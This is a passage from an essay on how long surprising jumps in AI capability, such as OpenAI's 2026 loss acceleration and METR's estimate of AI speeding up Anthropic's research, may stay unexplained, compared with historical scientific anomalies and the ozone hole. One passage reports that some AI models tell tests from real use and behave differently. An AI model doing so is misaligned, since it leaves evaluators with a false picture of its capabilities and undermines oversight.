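Loss alone cannot separate these causes. If loss follows a power law with an exponent of 0.05, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times as much effective computing power. A developer could use 37 times as much actual computing power, or 10 times as much with methods that are 3.7 times as efficient. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would show how much of the fall came from scale.

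The remaining explanation is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. OpenAI's researchers do use AI heavily. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) estimated from a published OpenAI chart that spending on AI output by the heavier users among them doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to about $7,500 per researcher per day. However, loss had been falling faster since February, so a summer surge could have sustained the change but not started it.

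| Explanation | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Measurement artefact | The same models show the same bend on a large, varied body of text, scored per character |
| Delayed research and unused computing power | Loss keeps falling at the new rate long after OpenAI has used up the backlog |
| Better data | Small models trained with equal compute on OpenAI's older and newer data do equally well |
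| AI speeding up its own development | Dated laboratory records show that people found the main improvements with little help from AI |

The second row may get an early test in 2027. At the rate since February, loss would fall from 0.76 into OpenAI's window of 0.68 to 0.70 in about five or six months, compared with roughly three years at the earlier rate. Several of the causes could also be acting together, in which case the useful question is how much each contributed.

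### How much AI contributed at Anthropic

The most detailed attempt to measure AI's contribution is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal test results, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team measured progress with Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, so its findings concern capabilities, not pretraining loss.

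METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

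METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but said other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The doubling matters for Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the reason for the increase. Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had apparently crossed this threshold.

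Other explanations also fit the published points. dprkay redrew METR's graph with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, followed by a slope about 1.6 times the earlier one, and this matched the data quite well too. One Anthropic researcher favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

Experiments need computing power of their own, separate from the final training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the assessment as some evidence that extra research labour helps even when training compute grows no faster, but noted that hiring or experiment compute might have sped up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, built a reply to METR on the second possibility, using the formula

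software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI doubles the amount of research labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5. But when researchers have twice as many ideas to test, it is worth giving them twice as much compute, and progress then becomes twice as fast. This attributes 55% of the speedup to labour and 45% to compute. Applying the same split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI's labour and 36% to the additional compute.

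Tadepalli is right that experiment compute could have grown faster even if training compute did not. But the split assumes that Anthropic expanded its experiments in proportion, which outsiders cannot check. The two figures also measure different things. If Anthropic bought the compute because AI had made it more useful, AI still set off the whole acceleration, even though labour alone would have produced only part of it.

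### The breaks of 2024 and 2025

People had argued over similar accelerations before. A model's time horizon, as METR defines it, is how long people take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons had doubled about every 7 months. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR suggested early on that this growth might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points. Results from later models confirmed the change, with a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

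Part of such a change can come from the scale used to measure it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally easy for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

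Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. Two trend lines fit the data best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data. The other three leaned towards mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works well.

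That pattern points to reinforcement learning, but within a few months developers also let models compute for longer and write out their reasoning. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that reinforcement learning was quickly catching up with pretraining in scale, and that this would bring progress forward only once, by less than a year.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, later applied the same idea to Anthropic. The 2024 break in the ECI was really a break in OpenAI's models, which then took the lead. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled. If each company sped up once, by about the same factor, Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of reinforcement learning later, with no need for AI assistance as the cause.

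This is a serious challenge to METR's 80%, and more data should help settle it. A late benefit from reinforcement learning should leave Anthropic's progress at a new, steady rate, whereas if AI is speeding up the work, the rate should keep rising as the models improve.

However, reinforcement learning cannot directly explain OpenAI's break in 2026, because pretraining loss does not depend on it. Reinforcement learning might have helped indirectly, if models improved by it wrote better training data or did some of the research.

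### Nine months before outsiders could see it

Outsiders recognised the acceleration in late November 2026, about nine months after the break in METR's fit, and had explanations to debate within days. OpenAI's staff must have seen the low losses much sooner, but no public record shows when they realised the trend had changed.

Some delay was unavoidable, because one good model is not enough to establish a trend. The gap between the old trend line and the new one grows by about 0.011 a month. If models normally stray from the line by 0.02, the gap would reach twice that after about four months, around June. If they stray by 0.04, it would reach twice that in September. On those assumptions, publishing each loss at release would have let outsiders, who had no other warning from the public indices, notice the acceleration two to five months earlier.

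Companies had commercial reasons to keep their loss figures private. Pachocki wrote that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but that the need for shared safety measures, possibly including limits based on loss, mattered more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the company publish how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power, but did not include pretraining loss.

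Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's team found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspected that the redacted evidence included loss figures, though he had no inside information. Anthropic published its loss curve a month after METR's assessment and 12 days after OpenAI published its own. The explanation lag has only just begun. Records of what each company changed and when could end it, but they are still private.

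## What the historical cases can show about AI

Nobody knows how long the 2026 acceleration in pretraining loss will go unexplained. One way to form an expectation is to look at how long earlier surprises took to explain. The argument from history goes like this:

1. Scientists keep finding real effects that existing theory does not explain.
2. Explaining such an effect often takes a long time, and nobody can tell beforehand how long.
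3. Jumps in AI capability resemble these effects in the ways that matter.
4. So people who plan for AI should not assume that an explanation will arrive in time.

"In time" means before someone has to make a decision, such as whether to release a model. The conclusion therefore depends on both how long explanations take and how soon decisions must be made.

### How often unexpected effects turn up

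Astronomers have kept some of the best counts of unplanned discoveries. The radio astronomer Ron Ekers listed 18 major astronomical discoveries made over 60 years. According to *The SKA Mid-frequency All-sky Continuum Survey* (2014), a proposal for a large radio telescope, astronomers had planned only seven of them. The other 11, about one every five and a half years, came from new technology or from observing the sky in a new way.

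The Hubble Space Telescope has a similar record. *Discovering the Unexpected in Astronomical Survey Data* (2016) looked at Hubble's ten greatest discoveries, as ranked by *National Geographic*. Only one had been a key project in the telescope's funding proposal. Individual scientists had planned four more, and the other five were unplanned, including the discovery of dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion.

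A lot probably remains to be found. *The Exploration of the Unknown* reports the astronomer Martin Harwit's estimate that people have seen perhaps 30% to 40% of the major phenomena that light, cosmic rays and other signals from space will ever reveal.

Developers of large AI models are like astronomers with a new telescope, because each larger model lets them look where nobody has looked before. *Discovering the Unexpected in Astronomical Survey Data* distinguishes new kinds of object, which people notice as oddities in images, from new phenomena, which they find only by comparing the properties of many objects with a theory. A model's sudden ability to add three-digit numbers is like a new kind of object. The acceleration in pretraining loss is more like the expansion of the universe, which astronomers could discover only by comparing many galaxies.

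These counts are good evidence that surprises recur, at least when people keep building more powerful instruments. But an unexpected discovery may be easy to explain once someone has made it. And lists of great discoveries leave out the surprises that turned out to be mistakes.

### Jumps in 38 technological trends

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It measured each one in years of earlier progress:

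size of jump = (new value − previous value) / earlier yearly progress − years since the previous value

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. If a new invention reaches 800 five years later, the record has risen by 100 years' worth of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

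AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. (Grace gives 37 at the start of her summary of the project and 38 at the end.) Twelve of the trends, or 32%, had at least one large and robust jump. Ten events caused them:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, in Egypt
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
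- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge, in New York
- the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War
- the first intercontinental missile
- nuclear weapons
- the yttrium superconductor of 1987

The yttrium compound raised the record temperature by about 58 K in one year, equal to about 140 years of progress at the earlier rate of 0.41 K a year. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per unit of weight, but that figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. Explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful in about a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. If explosives had kept quadrupling in power every thousand years, they would have taken about 5,600 years to reach that level,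 which is close to the group's estimate. At a constant gain every thousand years, they would have taken three million years. The choice of trend also matters for the *Great Eastern*, which was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a steeper curve that fits the data better.

The 32% is also too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts started from about 90 suggestions of things that might have jumped. It collected these by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for graphs with sudden steps. It then studied those for which it could find data, with no formal procedure for choosing among them. AI Impacts therefore offers its results only as a loose upper bound. Grace adds that much of the data seems at least somewhat unreliable. She expects that more work would change many details, but probably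 wouldn't change the list of ten events by more than three.

Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a ten-year jump. They were the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in ImageNet, an image-labelling contest that the neural network AlexNet won by a wide margin in 2012. But the ImageNet error rate could hardly have shown a ten-year jump. The winning rates were 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012. At 2.4 points a year, even a program that made no errors in 2012 would have been just under ten years ahead. AI Impacts also tried the logarithm and the inverse of the error rate, which don't have this ceiling, and found no ten-year jump there either. But the trend before 2012 was only two years long, so the ImageNet result is weak evidence that AI progresses smoothly.

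A more basic limit is that the survey counts jumps, and most of the ten were not mysterious. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, decided to build it that big. Only nuclear weapons and the yttrium superconductor depended on a newly discovered physical effect, and by 1945 physicists understood fission well. The superconductor is therefore the only one of the ten jumps that was unexplained when it happened.

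Some of the jumps were predictable. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds, but rockets could not carry a weapon across the Atlantic until they had enough range. A rocket with that range has to be very fast, so the speed record for delivering a weapon across the ocean was bound to jump as soon as a rocket could make the crossing. Grace points out that anyone following both trends could have predicted this. A task that requires an AI model to get 50 tokens right in a row has the same kind of threshold.

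The survey's most useful finding for AI may be that sharp changes in the rate of progress tend to coincide with jumps. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one such change, and in 14 of those trends, at least one coincided with a jump. After the discovery of the yttrium compound, record temperatures rose by 5.7 K a year instead of 0.41. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds, a laboratory that sees a jump should treat it as a possible change in the rate of progress and test the next few models more often.

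### Surprises that turned out to be mistakes

Some surprising effects disappear when people look harder. Four well-known ones took very different amounts of time:

| Claim | Announced | Abandoned by most specialists | Time | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polywater, a thick form of water | 1962 | 1973 | 11 years | Impurities in the samples |
| Cold fusion | March 1989 | November 1989 | 8 months | Errors in measuring heat and radiation |
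| Neutrinos faster than light | September 2011 | June 2012 | 9 months | A badly connected optical cable |
| LK-99, a room-temperature superconductor | July 2023 | August 2023 | Under 4 weeks | An impurity, copper sulphide |

Soviet chemists made polywater by condensing water vapour in very thin quartz tubes. It boiled at a higher temperature than ordinary water and froze at a lower one. Each tube held so little that chemical analysis was difficult, which is a large part of why the mistake lasted. Boris Deryagin, who had led the work, conceded in 1973 that impurities explained the unusual properties.

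Of the four cases, cold fusion cost governments the most. The chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that a simple cell with a palladium electrode gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could. About two weeks later, Utah's legislature set aside $5 million for cold fusion research. Most laboratories that tried the experiment could not reproduce the result, and a panel for the US Department of Energy concluded that November that the evidence was not convincing.

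The team that measured the neutrinos handled its surprise better. The particles seemed to arrive 60 billionths of a second early after travelling 730 kilometres. The team published the result as an anomaly and asked other physicists to look for the error, and by February 2012 it had itself found the loose cable.

False alarms weaken the argument from history, because a planner who sees an unexplained result does not know which kind it is. Time helps to separate them. Three of these four claims had collapsed within a year. Of the eight real effects compared below, five were still unexplained after a year or so. Suppose someone starts out thinking that a surprise is equally likely to be real or a mistake. If it is still standing and unexplained a year later, the chance that it is real becomes

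0.625 / (0.625 + 0.25) ≈ 71%

where 0.625 is five out of eight and 0.25 is one out of four. With so few cases, chosen because they are famous, the exact figure means little. But the direction is right: a surprise that many people have tried and failed to explain away deserves more weight than a new one.

AI has produced false alarms too, including abilities that seemed to appear abruptly because of all-or-nothing scoring, and the rapid repair that Rao's team first saw in misaligned models. Researchers exposed LK-99 within a month because its makers had published the recipe and dozens of laboratories could follow it. When a company reports a surprise in a private model, outsiders cannot repeat the test unless the company gives them access.

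### Eight real effects compared

Four more cases help to show how far the lags in fission, the background radiation and superconductivity were typical.

In February 1890, Arthur Goodspeed and William Jennings left some photographic plates near a discharge tube in Philadelphia, found strange round shadows on them, and put the plates away. In November 1895, Wilhelm Röntgen, in Germany, saw that such tubes gave off an unknown kind of ray, which he called X. In 1912, Max von Laue and two colleagues proved what X-rays are by showing that crystals scatter them in regular patterns, as expected of light with a very short wavelength.

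Jocelyn Bell, a student at Cambridge, noticed an odd radio signal on her charts in August 1967. In late November, a faster recording showed that the signal was a series of pulses 1.3 seconds apart. X-ray measurements of the Crab Nebula from just before then also contained pulses, according to *Serendipity in Astronomy* (2009), but nobody had analysed the data in a way that would reveal them. In 1968 Thomas Gold proposed that pulsars are spinning neutron stars and predicted that they would gradually slow down. By early 1969 astronomers had measured the Crab pulsar slowing.

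American satellites watching for secret nuclear tests recorded a burst of gamma rays on 2 July 1967. Scientists at Los Alamos found it in the data in 1969, and in 1973 they published 16 such bursts after ruling out the Earth and the Sun as sources. Astronomers confirmed in 2003 that the longer bursts come from collapsing massive stars, but did not confirm the origin of the shorter ones until 2017.

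The magnetic stripes on the Pacific floor make the fourth case. In 1966 new surveys confirmed the predictions of the account published in 1963.

| Effect | Recognition lag | Explanation lag | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 4.5 years (1934–1938) | 25 days to 6 weeks | 5 weeks: physicists at Columbia agree to keep quiet |
| Cosmic microwave background | 24 years (1941–1965) | About 1 year | Weeks: two laboratories agree to publish together |
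| Superconductivity in metals | Near zero (1911) | 46 years | No distinct act |
| Superconductivity in copper oxides | Near zero (1986) | Over 40 years, still open | Under a year: US agencies move money |
| X-rays | Nearly 6 years (1890–1895) | 16 years | Months: hospitals start using them |
| Pulsars | Under 6 months (1967) | About 1 year | Weeks: the Cambridge group delays its announcement |
| Gamma-ray bursts | 6 years (1967–1973) | 30 years | About 3 years: a space probe carries a detector for them |
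| Magnetic stripes | Near zero (1958) | 8 years | No distinct act |

Other people would choose some of these dates differently. *The Exploration of the Unknown*, for example, lists the background radiation under 1963, a year before Penzias and Wilson's first measurements. If the Los Alamos scientists recognised gamma-ray bursts in 1969, the recognition lag falls to two years and the explanation lag rises to 34. Such changes matter a lot for the short lags but hardly affect the long ones.

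The time it took to recognise a discovery did not predict the time it took to explain it. Fission and the background radiation went unrecognised for years and were then explained almost at once, while superconductivity was recognised almost at once but took years to explain. Institutions also did not wait longer to respond when an explanation was far off. They acted within a year on the copper oxides and X-rays because both had obvious uses.

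### Estimating the lag when one case is still open

An average of the explanation lags would have to leave out the copper oxides, whose lag has not ended, or pretend that it ended this year. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, avoids both. Put the cases in order of length. Each time an explanation arrives, take the share of the cases still open that stay open, and multiply all these shares together:

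share still unexplained after time t = product of (1 − cases explained / cases still open) for every explanation up to t

A censored case counts among the open ones for as long as anyone has watched it, and then drops out without counting as explained.

| Explanation lag in years | Still open just before | Explained | Share still unexplained | Same share without the copper oxides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
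| 0.1 (fission) | 8 | 1 | 7/8 = 87.5% | 85.7% |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 87.5% × 5/7 = 62.5% | 57.1% |
| 8 (magnetic stripes) | 5 | 1 | 62.5% × 4/5 = 50% | 42.9% |
| 16 (X-rays) | 4 | 1 | 50% × 3/4 = 37.5% | 28.6% |
| 30 (gamma-ray bursts) | 3 | 1 | 37.5% × 2/3 = 25% | 14.3% |
| 40+ (copper oxides) | 2 | 0 | 25% | |
| 46 (metals) | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

A quarter of the effects were still unexplained after 30 years. Excluding the copper oxides lowers that share to one in seven and reduces the average lag, which is the area under the curve, from 18.5 years to 14.6. Excluding unfinished cases always makes explanations seem to come sooner than they do, because the cases that take longest are the most likely to be unfinished.

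Sources disagree about whether the copper oxides belong in the table as an open case. Quanta Magazine's *High-Temperature Superconductivity Understood at Last* (2022) reported that an experiment had nearly settled the matter. In October 2026, the Dutch trade magazine Engineers Online reported in *Het mysterie van hoge-temperatuur-supergeleiding ontrafeld* (2026) that researchers had found the mechanism after a 40-year search, although so far in only one family of materials. A month later, *Roadmap on Nanoscale Superconductivity for Quantum Technologies* (2026) still described the mechanism in copper oxides as debated, so specialists have not yet accepted an explanation. The dispute has very little effect on the table's results. If Quanta was right and the lag ended after 36 years, the share unexplained after 30 years would still be 25%, and the average lag would be 17.3 years.

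The choice of effects in the table matters far more. Two teams discovered dark energy in 1998, and it is still unexplained 28 years later. Adding it as a second censored case raises the share unexplained after 30 years from 25% to 30%. With only eight cases, the standard error on the 25% is about 15 percentage points, so the true share could easily be 5% or 50%. The estimated share drops to zero at 46 years only because metals were the last case left.

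### Whether anyone could have predicted the lags

No effect in the table took between one and eight years to explain. Of the effects still unexplained after the first year or so, 60% (37.5 divided by 62.5) stayed unexplained for more than 16 years. In all three quick cases, most of the theory existed before anyone recognised the effect: the liquid-drop model of the nucleus, the hot early universe, and neutron stars, which two astronomers had proposed in 1934.

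That suggests guessing the lag by asking whether a suitable theory already exists. This rule would have failed for X-rays. Physicists had had a theory of light waves for 30 years when Röntgen discovered them, and many suspected at once that the rays were some kind of wave, but they had no grating fine enough to test this until von Laue thought of using crystals. The rule is also hard to apply beforehand. In 1911 nobody could have known that an explanation of superconductivity would have to wait for quantum mechanics, and in November 1938 nobody realised that existing theory could already explain fission.

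Experts don't seem to become more certain as the answer gets close. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, found that the people working on a major advance usually disagreed about what would work until someone did it. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed, and some Manhattan Project scientists thought the first bomb would fail completely. Korzekwa did not check his patterns rigorously, and thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one of the four he describes is mostly wrong. He also distinguishes uncertainty from ignorance. The people who argued over penicillin disagreed about whether it was stable and how well it would work as a drug, but they agreed that the mould made something that stopped bacteria. They mostly knew what they did not know, unlike the physicists who thought they were making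 new elements from uranium.

### Which effects get into the sample

The eight cases are all famous, which biases the sample in two ways. Historians write about great puzzles but not about odd readings that were explained the same day, so typical lags look too long. Prizes and textbooks favour effects that someone has explained, which makes lags look too short. In Schindler's list of Nobel Prizes, for example, the median time to the first correct idea was one year. These biases may not cancel out, and nobody has a list of all the effects that puzzled scientists in a given year, such as 1950, which would allow a proper estimate.

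No list could solve the problem for recognition lags, because an effect enters the sample only when someone recognises it. Effects that people are still misreading are missing. Kaplan–Meier estimation can account for a case that is known but unfinished, but not for one like the pulses in the Crab Nebula data if nobody ever goes back to look.

The historical record therefore supports a modest version of the second premise. The delay between a discovery and its explanation has ranged from weeks to more than 40 years, and experts at the time could not tell how long it would be. The record does not give a reliable estimate of how often the delay is long.

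### How AI differs from a physical effect

The argument is most open to challenge where it compares AI with physics. Some of the differences should make AI easier to explain.

AI models are easier to experiment on than gamma-ray bursts or ceramics. A developer can copy a model exactly, ask it the same question a thousand times and read every number inside it. Researchers can also change one part and observe the effect, as Baherwani's team did with attention patterns. Astronomers cannot rerun a gamma-ray burst; each one comes from an unpredictable place, and many last only seconds. Solid-state physicists cannot switch off a single interaction between the electrons in a ceramic. The greater ease of experimenting on models is probably the main reason researchers have proposed useful accounts of some surprising AI behaviours so quickly.

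AI may also help explain jumps in AI capability. A model can label internal features, write and run experiments, and search through far more hypotheses than a person could. AI has not yet explained high-temperature superconductivity in copper oxides, but AI models are much better suited to automated research than ceramics are, because every experiment on a model is a computation.

People also choose how large to make a model, as Brunel chose the size of his ship. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend in features of products, such as the size of ships, compared with 1.0 in technical features, such as the brightness of lamps. If a company trains a model with ten times as much computing power as its last one, a jump in scores needs much less explaining than it would from a model of the same size. Outsiders can take this into account only if they know how much computing power the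 company used.

Other differences point towards longer lags. A chemist can still make the 1986 superconductor from its published recipe, and it behaves as it did then, but AI companies replace their models within months. If an explanation takes 12 months and a new model appears every six, two successors will have arrived by the time anyone explains the first. This matters less if the explanation also applies to the successors. Induction heads appear in models of many sizes, which is encouraging, but the findings of Li's team suggest that emergent misalignment varies more between models.

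Physicists may face a version of this problem too. Bathinda asks whether one theory could cover the copper oxides, iron-based compounds and several other families of unusual superconductors, or whether each needs its own. All of these families superconduct near the point where some kind of magnetism weakens, and atomic vibrations don't seem to cause the resistance above the transition temperature in any of them. If each family still needs its own theory, each will have its own lag between discovery and explanation. The same could happen with AI, where a very good explanation of how one network adds numbers did not settle why grokking happens elsewhere.

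Secrecy is a bigger obstacle in AI than in most of the physical cases. The theorists who misread Ohm's noise figures could at least find them in a journal, whereas outsiders trying to explain the acceleration of 2026 don't have OpenAI's internal records. The nearest historical parallel is the discovery of gamma-ray bursts. The data stayed inside a weapons laboratory for several years after satellites recorded the bursts, though mostly because the bursts were hard to find and locate.

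Finally, some AI models can tell a test from real use and may behave differently in the two, which uranium cannot do. A researcher can then get a repeatable result that describes only how the model behaves in tests. The eight physical cases offer no precedent for this. It could lengthen the recognition lag most of all, since researchers have no reason to look for an explanation of a capability that a model does not display in testing.

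It is hard to say which set of differences matters more. If many people can reproduce a behaviour in an open model, the advantages of being able to copy and inspect the model should easily outweigh the disadvantages. If the behaviour appears only in a private frontier model, access may matter most, because the company's own staff would have all of these advantages and outsiders would have few.

### What still follows

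The historical cases give no good reason to expect AI capabilities to stay unexplained for decades. The effects in the table that took decades to explain were ones that researchers could not copy, could not take apart or could not study until someone invented a new branch of physics. AI's own record is short and skewed toward successful explanations, but it is more relevant than the history of superconductivity, and it suggests that explanations take months or a few years.

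Even so, the conclusion that planners should not count on a timely explanation holds up, mainly because decisions about AI come so quickly. Suppose that an unexplained capability has the same chance of being explained every month. If half of such capabilities get an explanation within m months, the share still unexplained after t months is

share unexplained = 2^(−t/m)

The table shows the result for several values of m and three deadlines.

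| Half are explained within | Still unexplained after 1 month | After 3 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| 4 months | 84% | 59% | 13% |
| 12 months | 94% | 84% | 50% |
| 48 months | 99% | 96% | 84% |

The constant monthly chance is a simplification. In the physical cases, the easy effects were explained first and the rest took longer, so the real figures for 12 months would probably be higher. The fastest of the well-known AI cases was emergent misalignment, for which an explanation was proposed after four months. If that were typical, a company with three months to decide on a release would still lack an explanation more often than not. For it to have one nearly nine times out of ten, explanations would have to arrive about four times faster.

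This version of the argument assumes only that explanations arrive after the decisions that depend on them must be made. Anyone can check that against AI's own record, so the argument holds even if AI is unlike physics. The historical cases also show that some surprises were far harder to explain than others, and that nobody could tell which ones at the start. It is therefore risky to rely on a plan that works only if the next jump can be explained as quickly as emergent misalignment, because it may instead resemble the sudden abilities that took about four years to trace in small models.

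Institutions responded to most of these effects before, or without, an explanation, so the cases do not support the stronger conclusion that people can do nothing sensible about a capability until someone explains it. An explanation would not always have been enough, either. With fission, governments were mostly waiting for figures on feasibility.

Korzekwa's work suggests that planners may also sometimes get a little time because the first version of a new technology is usually poor. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed within weeks. If a new AI capability also starts out unreliable, people may be able to study it before it becomes useful or dangerous. Nuclear weapons were the clearest exception he found, because a huge and urgent project solved the practical problems before testing anything. He expects the same could happen with AI under a multibillion-dollar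 effort, and leading models are now ordinarily trained that way.

The historical lesson that applies best to AI is that people can have evidence of something new without recognizing it. For most of the delay in identifying fission and the cosmic background radiation, people attributed the evidence to something familiar. AI testers can make the same mistake by dismissing a surprising score as noise, blaming a failure on a weak model, or ignoring one odd point in a loss curve. The ability to copy a model helps them only once they suspect there is something to find.

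## Acting before an explanation exists

Someone may have to decide whether to release an AI model before anyone can explain one of its new capabilities. Governments faced a similar decision in the 1980s. They agreed to restrict a group of industrial chemicals while scientists were still debating whether those chemicals had caused a sudden loss of ozone above Antarctica.

### Low readings over Antarctica

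Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Most of it lies between 10 and 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage DNA. Scientists measure the amount overhead in Dobson units. A hundred units of ozone, brought to ordinary surface pressure, would form a layer one millimetre thick.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their station at Halley Bay had dropped by roughly a third. In October 1983 it had fallen below 200 units for the first time.

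NASA's software flagged early American satellite readings of the ozone loss as suspect but did not throw them away. Two NASA scientists who worked on the data explained this in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018), correcting a popular story that the readings had been discarded. The former US diplomat Richard Benedick had told that story to the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005). The software compared each reading with standard profiles ranging from 200 to 650 units and flagged anything far outside that range. The team was months behind with its processing and reached the October 1983 data only in June 1984. It noticed the flagged readings within hours and soon ruled out a fault in the satellite.

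The team then looked for a measurement from the ground. The South Pole station, which the team trusted, had reported about twice as much ozone as the satellite. Gavin Schmidt (2017) explains in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* that the station's figure was wrong because its staff had read the wrong channels on their instrument. The next October's readings agreed with the satellite, and the team submitted a summary to a conference in December 1984.

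Other warnings were missed. Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm his low values, but his letter went to a centre that did not handle the satellite data. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, presented low readings from 1982 at a conference in 1984, but few people noticed. The recognition lag was about two and a half years, counted from Chubachi's readings.

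### Three explanations and two expeditions

Chemists already had a general theory of how people might damage the ozone layer. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, drift unchanged into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and frees their chlorine, which destroys ozone in two steps:

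Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is unchanged at the end of the cycle, so it can repeat it. But the theory predicted an ozone loss of only about 1% per decade, starting at a height of around 40 kilometres, whereas a third of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing every spring, mostly at around 20 kilometres. The second step of the cycle also needs single oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the lower stratosphere when the polar sun is low.

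Hartmann, Watson and colleagues, in *Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes*, set out the three explanations that scientists proposed.

| Proposed cause | How it would remove ozone | What the expeditions found |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine and bromine from industrial chemicals | Reactions in the very cold, isolated air over Antarctica | Over 100 times as much chlorine monoxide (ClO) as at middle latitudes |
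| A change in the winds | Rising air brings up ozone-poor air from below | Weather isolates and chills the air, but does not account for the chlorine monoxide |
| Solar activity | The sun produces extra nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone | Unusually low levels of nitrogen oxides |

The first expedition, a team of twenty according to the Lawrence Hall of Science's *Expedition to Antarctic*, worked from McMurdo Base from late August to early November 1986. Its measurements were evidence against the solar theory and for chlorine as the cause. In 1987 scientists flew two aircraft into the ozone hole from Punta Arenas, Chile. In August they found more ozone where there was more chlorine monoxide. By mid-September they found less ozone where there was more chlorine monoxide, as expected if chlorine was destroying the ozone.

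Susan Solomon, who led the 1986 team, had proposed with colleagues that year that clouds were the missing part of the chemistry. She and two co-authors describe the full mechanism in Physics Today (2014). Below about −80 °C, thin clouds form in the stratosphere, and reactions on their particles turn inactive chlorine compounds into chlorine gas. The first spring sunlight splits this gas into atoms, which react with ozone to form chlorine monoxide. Two chlorine monoxide molecules then join, and visible light is enough to break the pair and free the chlorine, so the cycle needs no single oxygen atoms. The cycle destroys 1 to 2% of the ozone a day.

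The ozone hole was a jump in the same sense as jumps in AI capability, although its cause had grown steadily. Benedick says chlorine over Antarctica had tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion with no visible effect. Ozone collapsed only after the concentration passed about 2 parts per billion. Hartmann and colleagues still could not explain this quantitatively after the second expedition.

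### What the negotiators relied on

| Date | Science | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their theory | |
| March 1985 | | Countries adopt the Vienna Convention and aim for a binding treaty by 1987 |
| May 1985 | The Halley Bay results appear | |
| August–November 1986 | First expedition | |
| December 1986 | | Formal talks begin |
| September 1987 | Second expedition under way | Countries sign the Montreal Protocol |
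| March 1988 | An international panel holds CFCs responsible for the hole | |

Countries signed the treaty 28 months after the Halley Bay paper and six months before the panel reported. The second expedition's preliminary results came out about two weeks after the signing. Judging by these dates alone, governments seem to have restricted CFCs because of an ozone hole that nobody could yet explain.

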